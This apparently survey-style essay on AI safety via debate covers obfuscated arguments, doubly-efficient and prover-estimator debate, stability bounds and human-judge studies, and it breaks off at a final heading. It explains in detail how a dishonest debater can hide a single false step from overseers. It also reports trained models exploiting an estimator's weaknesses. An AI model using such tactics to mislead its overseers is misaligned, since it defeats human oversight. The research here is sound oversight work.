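The tactic that the team could not stop first appeared when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. She was sure that it would if there were no friction, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and so water from that pipe would go further. When she switched back to the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

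Barnes and Christiano described such cases in general terms in *Debate update* (December 2020). An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument for a false conclusion in which no participant can find a faulty step. Both debaters know the conclusion is false. A few faulty steps are enough to invalidate the argument, but it is too long for anyone to find them by searching. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

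Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two secret primes. Bob, who is honest, says that it has smaller factors. He bases this on a primality test, a quick procedure that can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and he gives a proof that the test works. Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime. In a slightly simplified version of her argument, she needs to rule out factors only up to the square root, because any number that isn't prime has one in that range. She picks a number $X$ within the range and makes two claims:

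1. No factor is smaller than $X$.
2. No factor lies between $X$ and the square root.

Bob knows that one of these is false, but he has to guess which. If he could always tell which half contained the factor, he could find it in about a thousand halvings, and no known method can factor numbers of this size in a reasonable time. After enough wrong guesses, Alice is defending a true claim, such as "this particular number does not divide RSA-2048", which the judge can confirm with one division.

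The same trick works in ordinary subjects. Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that it is true and that it supports her answer, and defends both points the same way.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where one can check exactly what happens. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice chooses a claim $A$ that has a 50% chance of being true and asserts both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$. The arrow means "if … then", and the whole statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. If $A$ is true, then $A \Rightarrow F$ is false. If $A$ is false, then $A$ itself is the mistake. Either way, exactly one of her two steps is false. She can split any step $S$ again by choosing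 another 50% claim, $B$, and asserting

$$B \Rightarrow S \quad\text{and}\quad (B \Rightarrow S) \Rightarrow S.$$

If $S$ is true, both of these are true. If $S$ is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on $B$. Each round doubles the number of steps but never adds a second mistake. After ten rounds, Alice has 1,024 steps, and the one false step is equally likely to be any of them.

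Suppose an argument has 1,000 plausible steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half and choosing a half doesn't help, because he has to guess correctly about ten times in a row. If he also has to give up points for each choice, he will almost never win them back.

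The judge learns very little from checking a correct step. The table shows what happens if the judge initially thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as to contain one false step.

| Different steps checked at random | Chance of finding the false step, if there is one | Judge's confidence in the argument if every check passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.03% |
| 100 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
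| 900 | 90% | 90.9% |

An argument is much easier to test if its conclusion fails only when many steps are false. If 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be false for the conclusion to fail, checking 30 steps at random would expose a bad argument about 96% of the time.

### Why "there is a mistake somewhere" is not a refutation

Bob could correctly tell the judge that Alice's argument must contain a mistake, even though he doesn't know where. Suppose that in the next debate Bob gives a sound argument with 1,000 steps, and Alice makes the same objection. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other says contains a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks in the sound argument will be correct, and so will almost any step in the obfuscated one. If the judge accepts the objection, Alice can defeat every long argument without finding a mistake in it. If the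 judge rejects it, she can win with obfuscated arguments.

The judge could tell the two cases apart if Bob could show that Alice would have found any mistake in his argument. This is why Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate. Bob can explain that a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. Alice's failure to find a mistake therefore supports his proof, while his failure to find a factor is little evidence for her argument. But a debater can't always give such an explanation, and mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

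The physics debates were harder to judge. Barnes and Christiano compared obfuscated arguments with honest ones about the same kind of problem. Two of the honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. At the bottom of these trees, the debaters' biggest disagreements were over whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim in a subject they didn't understand. As in Ought's trees, small doubts add up. If an argument has 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to be right, the whole argument has only about a 29% chance of being right.

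Refusing to accept any long argument that depends on every step would rule out a lot of what experts know. An expert's own reasons may be short because they use concepts that took years to learn, but an argument that a layperson can check has to spell those concepts out. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. A judge who accepts only short arguments would therefore have to turn down many good proposals, like the supervisors who refuse a particle accelerator because they can't follow the physics.

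Obfuscated arguments are hard to tell from honest ones. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached a belief, but an honest one may not either, because a debater who relied on intuition has to construct a longer argument for the judge. A reader of the post suggested holding a debate about whether the argument was suspicious. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the honest debater to have trouble justifying the suspicion. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will be messier than another without being able to say why.

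Barnes told Filan, for example, that in a debate about mechanics she might suspect an argument because reasoning about energy is usually simpler than reasoning about forces. But in quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. So the honest debater may recognise an obfuscated argument through the kind of trained intuition that is hard to pass on to a judge through debate.

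### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues avoids the problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. An opponent with that power would factor RSA-2048, point to the half that contains the factor and win. By 2020, researchers had known for several years that debate might fail when the best play was too hard to compute. The new finding that year was that people could apparently create such situations in ordinary debates about physics.

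Barnes and Christiano had always expected real debaters to have limited computing power. They had hoped that an AI system could still represent a problem efficiently enough to find its way around an argument far too long for anyone to write out, and then explain whichever parts the judge needed to see. They came to see this as too optimistic. They now thought that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater has the resources to verify. This corresponds to the complexity class MA, which contains problems where one party writes out a complete proof of manageable length and a checker, who may use random numbers, goes through it quickly.

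For an argument of only 1,000 steps, this isn't much of a restriction. A developer could have the debaters write out everything and train a model to check each step as a person would. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer who can do this doesn't need a complicated debate. But debate was meant to handle arguments that nobody could write out in full. The prime-counting game can handle such arguments only because Bob knows which half to challenge each time.

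Barnes and colleagues describe how a similar counting game fails when Bob can't tell where Alice's count is wrong. Both debaters know the true total but can only estimate the counts for large parts of the range. Alice claims a total that is slightly too high and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. Bob's estimates aren't accurate enough to show that either half is wrong, so he picks one at random. The excess shrinks each time they split the range, so by the time they reach a range small enough to count, Alice's figure is probably correct.

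### The same problem in amplification

This can happen in amplification even if nobody is dishonest. According to Barnes and Christiano, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and asks copies of the model whether each range contains a factor. The model can't tell which range contains the factor, so its best answer for each one is "no", which is right for 999 of the 1,000. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Distillation then trains the model to give this wrong answer immediately, even though it could have found the right one with a primality test.

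An overseer who checked a few of the sub-answers would almost certainly find them correct, but she would see much the same thing if the person had chosen a good decomposition and reached the right answer. Barnes and Christiano argue that one can't always tell a good decomposition from a bad one without unpacking both completely. They made this argument only briefly, in reply to a reader, and it doesn't show how often people would choose a bad decomposition by accident. Amplification has no opponent who gains by creating the problem, but also none who would warn the overseer that the conclusion is false.

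### How far the result goes

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose it if it were wrong. The argument must be either short enough for the checks to find a single mistake or robust enough to hold unless many steps are false. Such arguments may still be too long for an unaided person to understand, so debate would remain useful. But they may have to be small compared with the computation used in training, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified with such arguments.

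The evidence from the debates is fairly weak. As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. Barnes told Filan that the researchers had mostly looked the arguments over themselves, and that other people shouldn't necessarily be convinced. AI models might also be better at constructing such arguments than people, who aren't naturally very good at it.

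Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) are more confident in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They think debaters are likely to end up using obfuscated arguments in some settings, because the tactic appeared unplanned in the human debates. That seems plausible, since training rewards whatever wins, but those debates didn't involve training a model. The logical construction does show that such arguments exist, but not that a debater could build convincing ones about, say, economic policy.

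Barnes and Christiano left two ways forward. One is to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find mistakes. Later debate rules follow this approach, including those in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), under which a debater with limited computing power can win by arguing for the correct answer. The other is to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data, without making it defend each conclusion in a debate. Barnes and Christiano had been considering "learning the prior" as a way to do this, and expected to learn more about it from theory and experiments on AI models than from further debates between people.

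## Debate rules that require arguments to survive small errors

Barnes and Christiano were left with two kinds of argument that a judge might trust, short arguments and arguments whose conclusion holds unless many steps are false. Researchers have since designed debate rules for both kinds. Rules from 2023 require the debater to write out the whole argument. Rules from 2025 and 2026 let her leave most of it unwritten, but she must give a *stable decomposition* of each claim, which is a split where a few wrong sub-answers would not change the conclusion.

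### Writing out every step

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind set out the 2023 rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The paper starts with the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. One misplaced comma can cost millions, so somebody should check every passage, but no developer can pay lawyers to read every draft the model produces in training. A later post about this work, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, adds an example of deliberate deception. Robert Moses held no elected office but gained enormous power in New York by putting a few key phrases into laws. The legislators who voted for these laws didn't know how much power they were giving him.

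Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question with yes or no. The debaters know enough about people to predict its answers, but the judge has to ask real people, so only the judge's questions need to be limited. As in cross-examination, Alice writes out every step, and wherever the task calls for judgement, she writes what she predicts a person would say. The judge checks only the step that Bob challenges, and so has to ask a person at most one question.

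The paper also proves that if a task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater can win with on the order of $T\log T$ steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million-step task, that is about twenty times the work of doing the task, up to a constant factor. The protocol is called *doubly-efficient debate* because the amount of work is feasible for both the honest debater and the judge. Alice can't obfuscate because every step is written out and small enough for a person to check, so Bob can find a mistake by reading them all.

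People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol has Alice predict the probability that a person would agree with her. Suppose a researcher wants to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because it has a clear methodological flaw, and predicts that 75% of people would agree. If Bob challenges her prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

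Small errors in such predictions can add up. In a task with a thousand steps, an error of a tenth of a percentage point at each step could change the outcome completely. The theorem therefore requires that if every human answer becomes at most 1 percentage point more or less likely, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than $K$ percentage points, for some modest $K$. The number of human answers the judge needs grows as $K^2$ but doesn't depend on the length of the task. Still, even $K=1$ requires about 20 million answers with the constants in the published protocol. One could presumably reduce that a great deal, since the constants come from a proof and weren't chosen to keep the number of answers low.

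The main restriction is that somebody has to be able to write out the argument. A model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its entire training data, and an argument that justified the rule to a person might be as long as the data. Recursion could reduce the writing, but it would let obfuscated arguments work again. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that make sense to the AI, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. Alice could write the short version, let Bob pick one step, and then explain only that step to the person, which takes 2,000 steps in total instead of a million. But Bob would have to know which step is wrong before he sees the explanation.

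*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. If she claims to know which ranges contain factors of a huge number, he multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of her about the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she pretends to know it. But Alice could reply that she doesn't know, and for some problems, producing an example with a known answer is as hard as solving one. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers said they didn't know how to make this work but had found a better protocol.

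### Putting probabilities on the parts

The better protocol was *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025. Bob no longer has to find the mistake in Alice's argument. He only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in dispute is true.
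2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points from him. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
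5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2. At the last level, a person judges the claim directly.

This helps against obfuscation. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges that seem equally likely to contain one, and claims that each range is empty. Bob knows from a primality test that exactly one of these subclaims is false, but not which, so he can give each a 90% probability of being true. These probabilities fit his estimate that the number is not prime, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She could pick a range and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she would be right and gain a little, since the correct probability is 100%. The tenth time it is 0%, and she loses nine times as much. She gains nothing on average because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

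Bob might also be the dishonest one. Suppose the claim is true, but he gives it a probability of 20%, which is 80 percentage points too low. If he then gives honest estimates for the subclaims, they imply that the claim is almost certainly true, and Alice scores points for the contradiction. To avoid this, he must also give wrong estimates for the subclaims, and Alice, who knows the right answers, chooses the one where he is furthest off. But if she has claimed that 100 subclaims are all true and that her conclusion needs every one of them, he can stay consistent by being wrong by less than one percentage point on each, which leaves Alice with hardly any error to point to.

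The protocol therefore requires stability. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion wrong}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, even if the errors coincide in the most harmful way. If $\rho=4$, Bob needs an error of at least 20 points in some subclaim to make the claim look 80 points less likely. One level down he needs an error of at least 5 points, and below that 1.25 points. The points at stake quadruple at each level to make up for this. If a person catches him in the end, he loses more than he gained by lying at the start.

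Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the protocol to code review. A reviewer who sees one giant function can often tell that it probably has bugs without being able to find any. That suspicion would not help him in an ordinary debate, but in this protocol he can express it as low probabilities. The programmer then has to supply enough tests that the code would still look sound if a few of them were uninformative.

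An honest Alice needs a stable decomposition to win, but Bob can resist a dishonest Alice without one. Stability therefore affects whether the protocol is useful, not whether it is safe. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects them along with false arguments.

The theorem also has practical limits. Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of sub-answers, and the upper bound on his work contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy, but its procedure for constructing that strategy uses the correct answers, which nobody has. Developers would have to hope that training finds the strategy anyway.

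The original theorem also contained an error. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of each subclaim given that earlier ones are true). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that this didn't work. They joined the paper for its July 2026 revision, which uses the definition given above.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in 2026. In the version by Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim by a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "the claim holds if most of the subclaims do". If Bob then shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. After a fixed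 number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

Li and colleagues return to their AI agent that does social science research. Alice defends a modelling assumption in its paper, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 qualify. If most of the 99 don't, at most 49 qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of finding a false one.

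If Alice says that 50 of the 99 qualify, a single false subclaim may be enough to mislead, and checking one subclaim at random might find it only one time in 50. Bob wins by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues consider this a natural rule for arguments that rely on fuzzy human judgements, because people will get some of those judgements wrong.

*Fractional block sensitivity* measures how hard it can be to find false subclaims that overturn the conclusion, and it equals the $\rho$ in the definition of stability. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is $\rho$. If errors have overturned the conclusion and Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to these smallest weights, he has at least a $1/\rho$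 chance of picking a false one. In the example, each of the 66 subclaims gets a weight of 1/17, so $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

| What Alice says about 99 subclaims | Errors that would overturn her conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All are true, and one would be enough | 99 of 99 | 1 |
| All are true, and she needs a majority | 50 of 99 | 2.0 |
| 66 are true, and she needs a majority | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
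| 50 are true, and she needs a majority | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| All are true, and she needs every one | 1 of 99 | 99 |

Subclaims can have different weights. Suppose Alice's conclusion also needs the agent's own data to be genuine. That subclaim gets a weight of 1, because it can overturn the conclusion alone, and $\rho$ rises only from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob then picks that subclaim about one time in five. An argument can therefore include a few indispensable steps, but not many.

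The chance of catching a lie shrinks with every level of the tree. If the tree has $d=3$ levels, each claim splits into $q=99$ subclaims and $\rho=4$, Bob finds a false leaf with probability at least $1/\rho^d=1/4^3=1/64$. About 190 runs of the debate, each ending in one human judgement, give a 95% chance of catching Alice. Checking every leaf would take $q^d=99^3=970{,}299$ judgements.

This is a large saving, but it means a liar may need only about one in 64 of the leaves she relies on to be false. With ten levels, that becomes one in a million, and catching her takes millions of runs. Christiano warned in 2018 that slight disagreements about small claims might grow into large ones further up. Stability limits how fast these disagreements grow but does not stop them from growing.

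Bob only solves a small optimisation problem and draws a random number, which a simple program could do. The protocol is in effect a well-organised version of the random checks that Barnes and Christiano considered the only safe basis for trust. Its main advance is that the checks can follow an argument nobody has written out, since Alice produces only the branches Bob picks. She still has to know the right answer to every subclaim, or she may lose when defending a true claim.

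The protocol also requires that everyone can see that the subclaims, if true, would settle the main claim. This is easy in a formal problem. In Ought's example of the banned film, every subclaim might have been true without supporting the main claim, so checking subclaims at random would have found no error. Li and colleagues let the agreed rule reject splits that people can't easily verify, but this may exclude many arguments in ordinary language.

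### Guarantees on average and for every question

The two protocols for stable arguments have different guarantees. Prover-estimator debate has an *average-case* guarantee. If training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers correctly on all but a small fraction of the questions she normally receives, but the theorem doesn't restrict which ones she gets wrong. If an AI company asks for help with 10,000 research questions and 50 of the answers are false, those 50 might all concern whether the next model is safe. The protocol from Li and colleagues has a *worst-case* guarantee. For any particular question, however unusual, enough runs of the debate will almost certainly catch a false answer.

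The two protocols also rely on different kinds of equilibrium. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best way to play no matter what the opponent does. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, and Bob's random picks work against any lie. Prover-estimator debate has a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that this particular Alice can't tell them from the truth. If she learns a new way to tell them apart, he may need new probabilities.

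This matters because both debaters keep changing during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he always has a nearly ideal response to her current strategy. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train. That seems likely, but they report no experiments.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate. Two copies of a small, one-billion-parameter language model debated answers to reading comprehension questions, and larger commercial models took the place of the human judge. Guan and Hou report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies. They conclude that training may not find a strategy even if it is an equilibrium in theory.

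That could well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Even without training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Training lasted at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, or about 20 times. The estimator also learned to match the judge's verdicts instead of trying to beat the prover, so the models weren't quite playing the game in the theorem. Guan and Hou argue that the small scale doesn't explain the failure, but an experiment of this size can hardly show that.

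Even with capable models, the reward for honesty may be small. In the three-level example with $\rho=4$, a lying Alice might win 63 debates out of 64, so a developer would have to run dozens of debates on the same question to see much difference between her and an honest debater.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of questions needed. Suppose the judge and an honest Bob work together as one checker, who sees Alice's whole tree but can learn what people think about a leaf only by asking. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and no two leaves contain the same question, the checker needs a number of questions at least proportional to $\rho^d$. To be right 95% of the time in the example with 64, the checker needs at least 58 questions. The protocol needs about 190, so in this example it can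 be improved by not much more than a factor of three.

For any checker who asks $m$ questions, the proof uses a set of leaves that would overturn the conclusion if their answers changed. The checker has at most an $m/\rho^d$ chance of examining any leaf in this set. If none of the questions reaches the set, the checker can't distinguish the original world from one in which exactly those answers are different, so the checker gives the same verdict in both worlds and is wrong in one.

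This limit holds for doubly-efficient debate even though its judge asks only one question, because the limit also counts the work Bob does to find out what people would say. In such a debate about the same tree, he would have to go through all 970,299 leaves before he could point to the false one.

The bound applies when the checker can ask for human judgements but can't inspect how they are produced. In classical theory, a verifier who can read the program behind the answers can often check a long computation with much less work than running it. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because the verifier would essentially have to read the code that produces it. They find it more promising to assume that people are not complete black boxes, or to make better use of Bob's abilities. Their proof already allows Bob to question Alice as much as he likes, but it doesn't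 assume that her computing power is limited.

If Bob mostly makes random picks, the protocol may not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a protocol can work without one. They object that debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a single AI has to convince the judge, as in consultancy, but the judge accepts only what passes a series of mathematical checks. If changing up to 1% of the human answers never changes the conclusion, the judge needs on the order of 100 human answers, and more if some questions depend on the answers to others.

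This again requires stability. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work for every computation that relies on an oracle. If the conclusion depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues' protocols also need a complete formal description of the computation in advance, which nobody could write for most fuzzy tasks. Debaters, by contrast, can invent their subclaims as they go.

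An opponent who understands the subject can still do better than picking at random if he knows where the mistake is. Irving made this assumption explicit in a discussion of prover-estimator debate, saying that Bob needs to know what Alice knows. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Bob needs far less knowledge in Li and colleagues' version, so their guarantee should hold up better when the debaters are unequal.

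### Which questions have stable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable in fields where people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as empirical science and law. A claim that most studies find a drug effective can survive the discovery that some of the studies were flawed. A verdict based on several witnesses can survive the discovery that one of them was unreliable, if any two would have been enough.

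Long proofs are the clearest example of arguments that lack stability, because one false step can make the whole proof worthless. A proof of 1,024 steps has $\rho=1{,}024$ if Alice lists all the steps at once. Splitting the proof in half repeatedly doesn't help. Each claim needs both of its halves, so it has a $\rho$ of only 2, but over ten levels of halving this multiplies to $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and following a random path through the tree is no better than checking a random step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematics to proof-checking software such as Lean and using debate for everything that software can't check. This would work well if questions divided neatly into those settled by proof and those settled by weighing evidence.

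The answers to many practical questions can change if a single supporting claim is wrong. A particle accelerator may need thousands of parts to work together, and "this program has no security hole" is a claim about every line of the program. The social science paper is probably an intermediate case. It needs genuine data, correct code, a suitable statistical method and an honest report, but plenty of evidence might support each of these. Four indispensable claims, each with a $\rho$ of 4 at the level below, give a combined sensitivity of 16, which is manageable. The sensitivity can become too high when there are many indispensable claims, or when each of them depends on its own list of indispensable claims.

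Adding evidence can sometimes make an argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The construction takes majority votes, as John von Neumann did to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. It was in the first version of the theory but is not in the revised paper. Brown-Cohen and Irving already doubted that a judge could tell whether three pieces of evidence were independent. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This removes random errors but not mistakes that most people share, which are a weak point for debate according to UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

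Barnes, whose debates had revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem is. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She already believed that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was in accepting honest arguments that look similar, and a stability requirement rejects many of those. For example, an honest proof that a primality test works is unstable, even though the debaters could quickly find any mistake in it. Barnes would like a protocol that recognises such cases, where the debaters would know where to look if something were wrong.

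She also acknowledged that the problem might be rarer than her experiments suggested. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct on most subjects. The honest debaters in the physics debates may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her and said that the experiments since 2020 had mostly been too weak to detect the problem.

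Nobody has yet measured how often real questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case, proposed a test in the same discussion. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge doesn't see, and they argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural, much as a researcher might defend a choice of project. Pfau said it is unclear what would count as independent evidence that one proof is more natural.

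## How well human judges weigh arguments

Every debate ends with a person judging a claim, even if that claim is only one leaf of an enormous tree of claims. The theorems behind the debate rules concern the rest of the tree, with the person's answer taken as given. If people misjudge the leaves, debaters can follow the rules perfectly and still reach a false conclusion.

Developers rely on human judgement at every stage of alignment training, but Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that researchers have barely examined the psychology behind it. They list five weaknesses: people's judgements are biased and depend on context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they often lack the expertise to verify an answer. Debate is meant to make up for the missing expertise,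 but judges still have the other four weaknesses.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

After Barnes and colleagues held debates about physics in 2019 and 2020, many researchers turned to reading comprehension, where the answers are known and the experimenter controls who sees the text. Carro, Mester and colleagues describe the results as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a passage. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better after debates than after consultancy.

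In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used AI models as the debaters. The models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judge had only their arguments. Debate helped again, and human judges were more accurate than AI judges. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

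Much of this success probably comes from hiding the text from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate helps in these experiments by bringing out evidence from the passage. A judge with time to read the story would not need the debaters, but the supervisors of the particle accelerator could read every document the AI has and still not understand the design.

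### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues used no hidden text and relied instead on what the judges didn't know. They chose ten technologies that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In each pair, one statement was true and the other was false but plausible. For example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

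Participants first stated a general belief about the technology, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half started with the false general belief. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In the supersonic debate, one copy mentioned Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

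In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for a statement the researchers had assigned it. Other participants read a debate and then either answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology, discussed the debate in a small group, or discussed it with two AI models. The analysis covers 507 human decisions across the five experiments. The researchers also worked out how groups of three would have voted.

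| What people did after their first answer | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Read a debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | No |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% | No |
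| Read a debate, then voted by simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

The main result, the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The final score alone is weak evidence that they did better than chance, since 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. They also started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have improved their score on average.

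How people changed their minds is better evidence that the debates helped. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the true statement, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the false one. If the arguments had just confused people, both groups should have switched at similar rates. After consultancy, 16 of 80 people switched to the truth and 18 away from it.

Consultancy, in which people hear from a single adviser, also increased their confidence more than debate did. Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after debate. It rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, even though accuracy fell slightly.

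People who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20% correct to 44%, but most of them were still wrong after reading the debate. A correct general belief can also mislead people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19 and climate change, gives the example of someone who rightly believes that masks protect against the virus and so may misjudge the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Debate also beat consultancy in that study, although participants gained less from debate than Carro's did.

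Lying may have been unusually hard in Carro's debates. The researchers required the dishonest debater to stay consistent with the false general belief, so in the supersonic debate it had to insist that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed, which anyone who had heard of Concorde could reject. Developers also train models like Claude to be truthful, and some of the same researchers reported in 2025 that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. A dishonest debater that chose its own lie and had practised defending it might do much better.

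The answer key may also contain errors, because no domain experts checked the statements. For example, one statement marked as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which an expert might well dispute.

### Whether the benefit carries over

If reading about supersonic flight policy corrects a person's picture of supersonic aircraft in general, it should also help that person answer other questions about them. This would matter for training, because nobody can hold a debate about every question. It would also fit Christiano's hope that arguments would improve the intuition behind an answer as well as the answer itself.

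Carro and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. Participants who read a debate and then answered a related question were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers point out that participants who answered the question under debate did almost the same, at 57.6%, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Debate could therefore have had a large effect on the original question and none on the related one. People who started with the correct general belief did slightly worse on the related question than on their first one.

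### Confidence, voting and discussion

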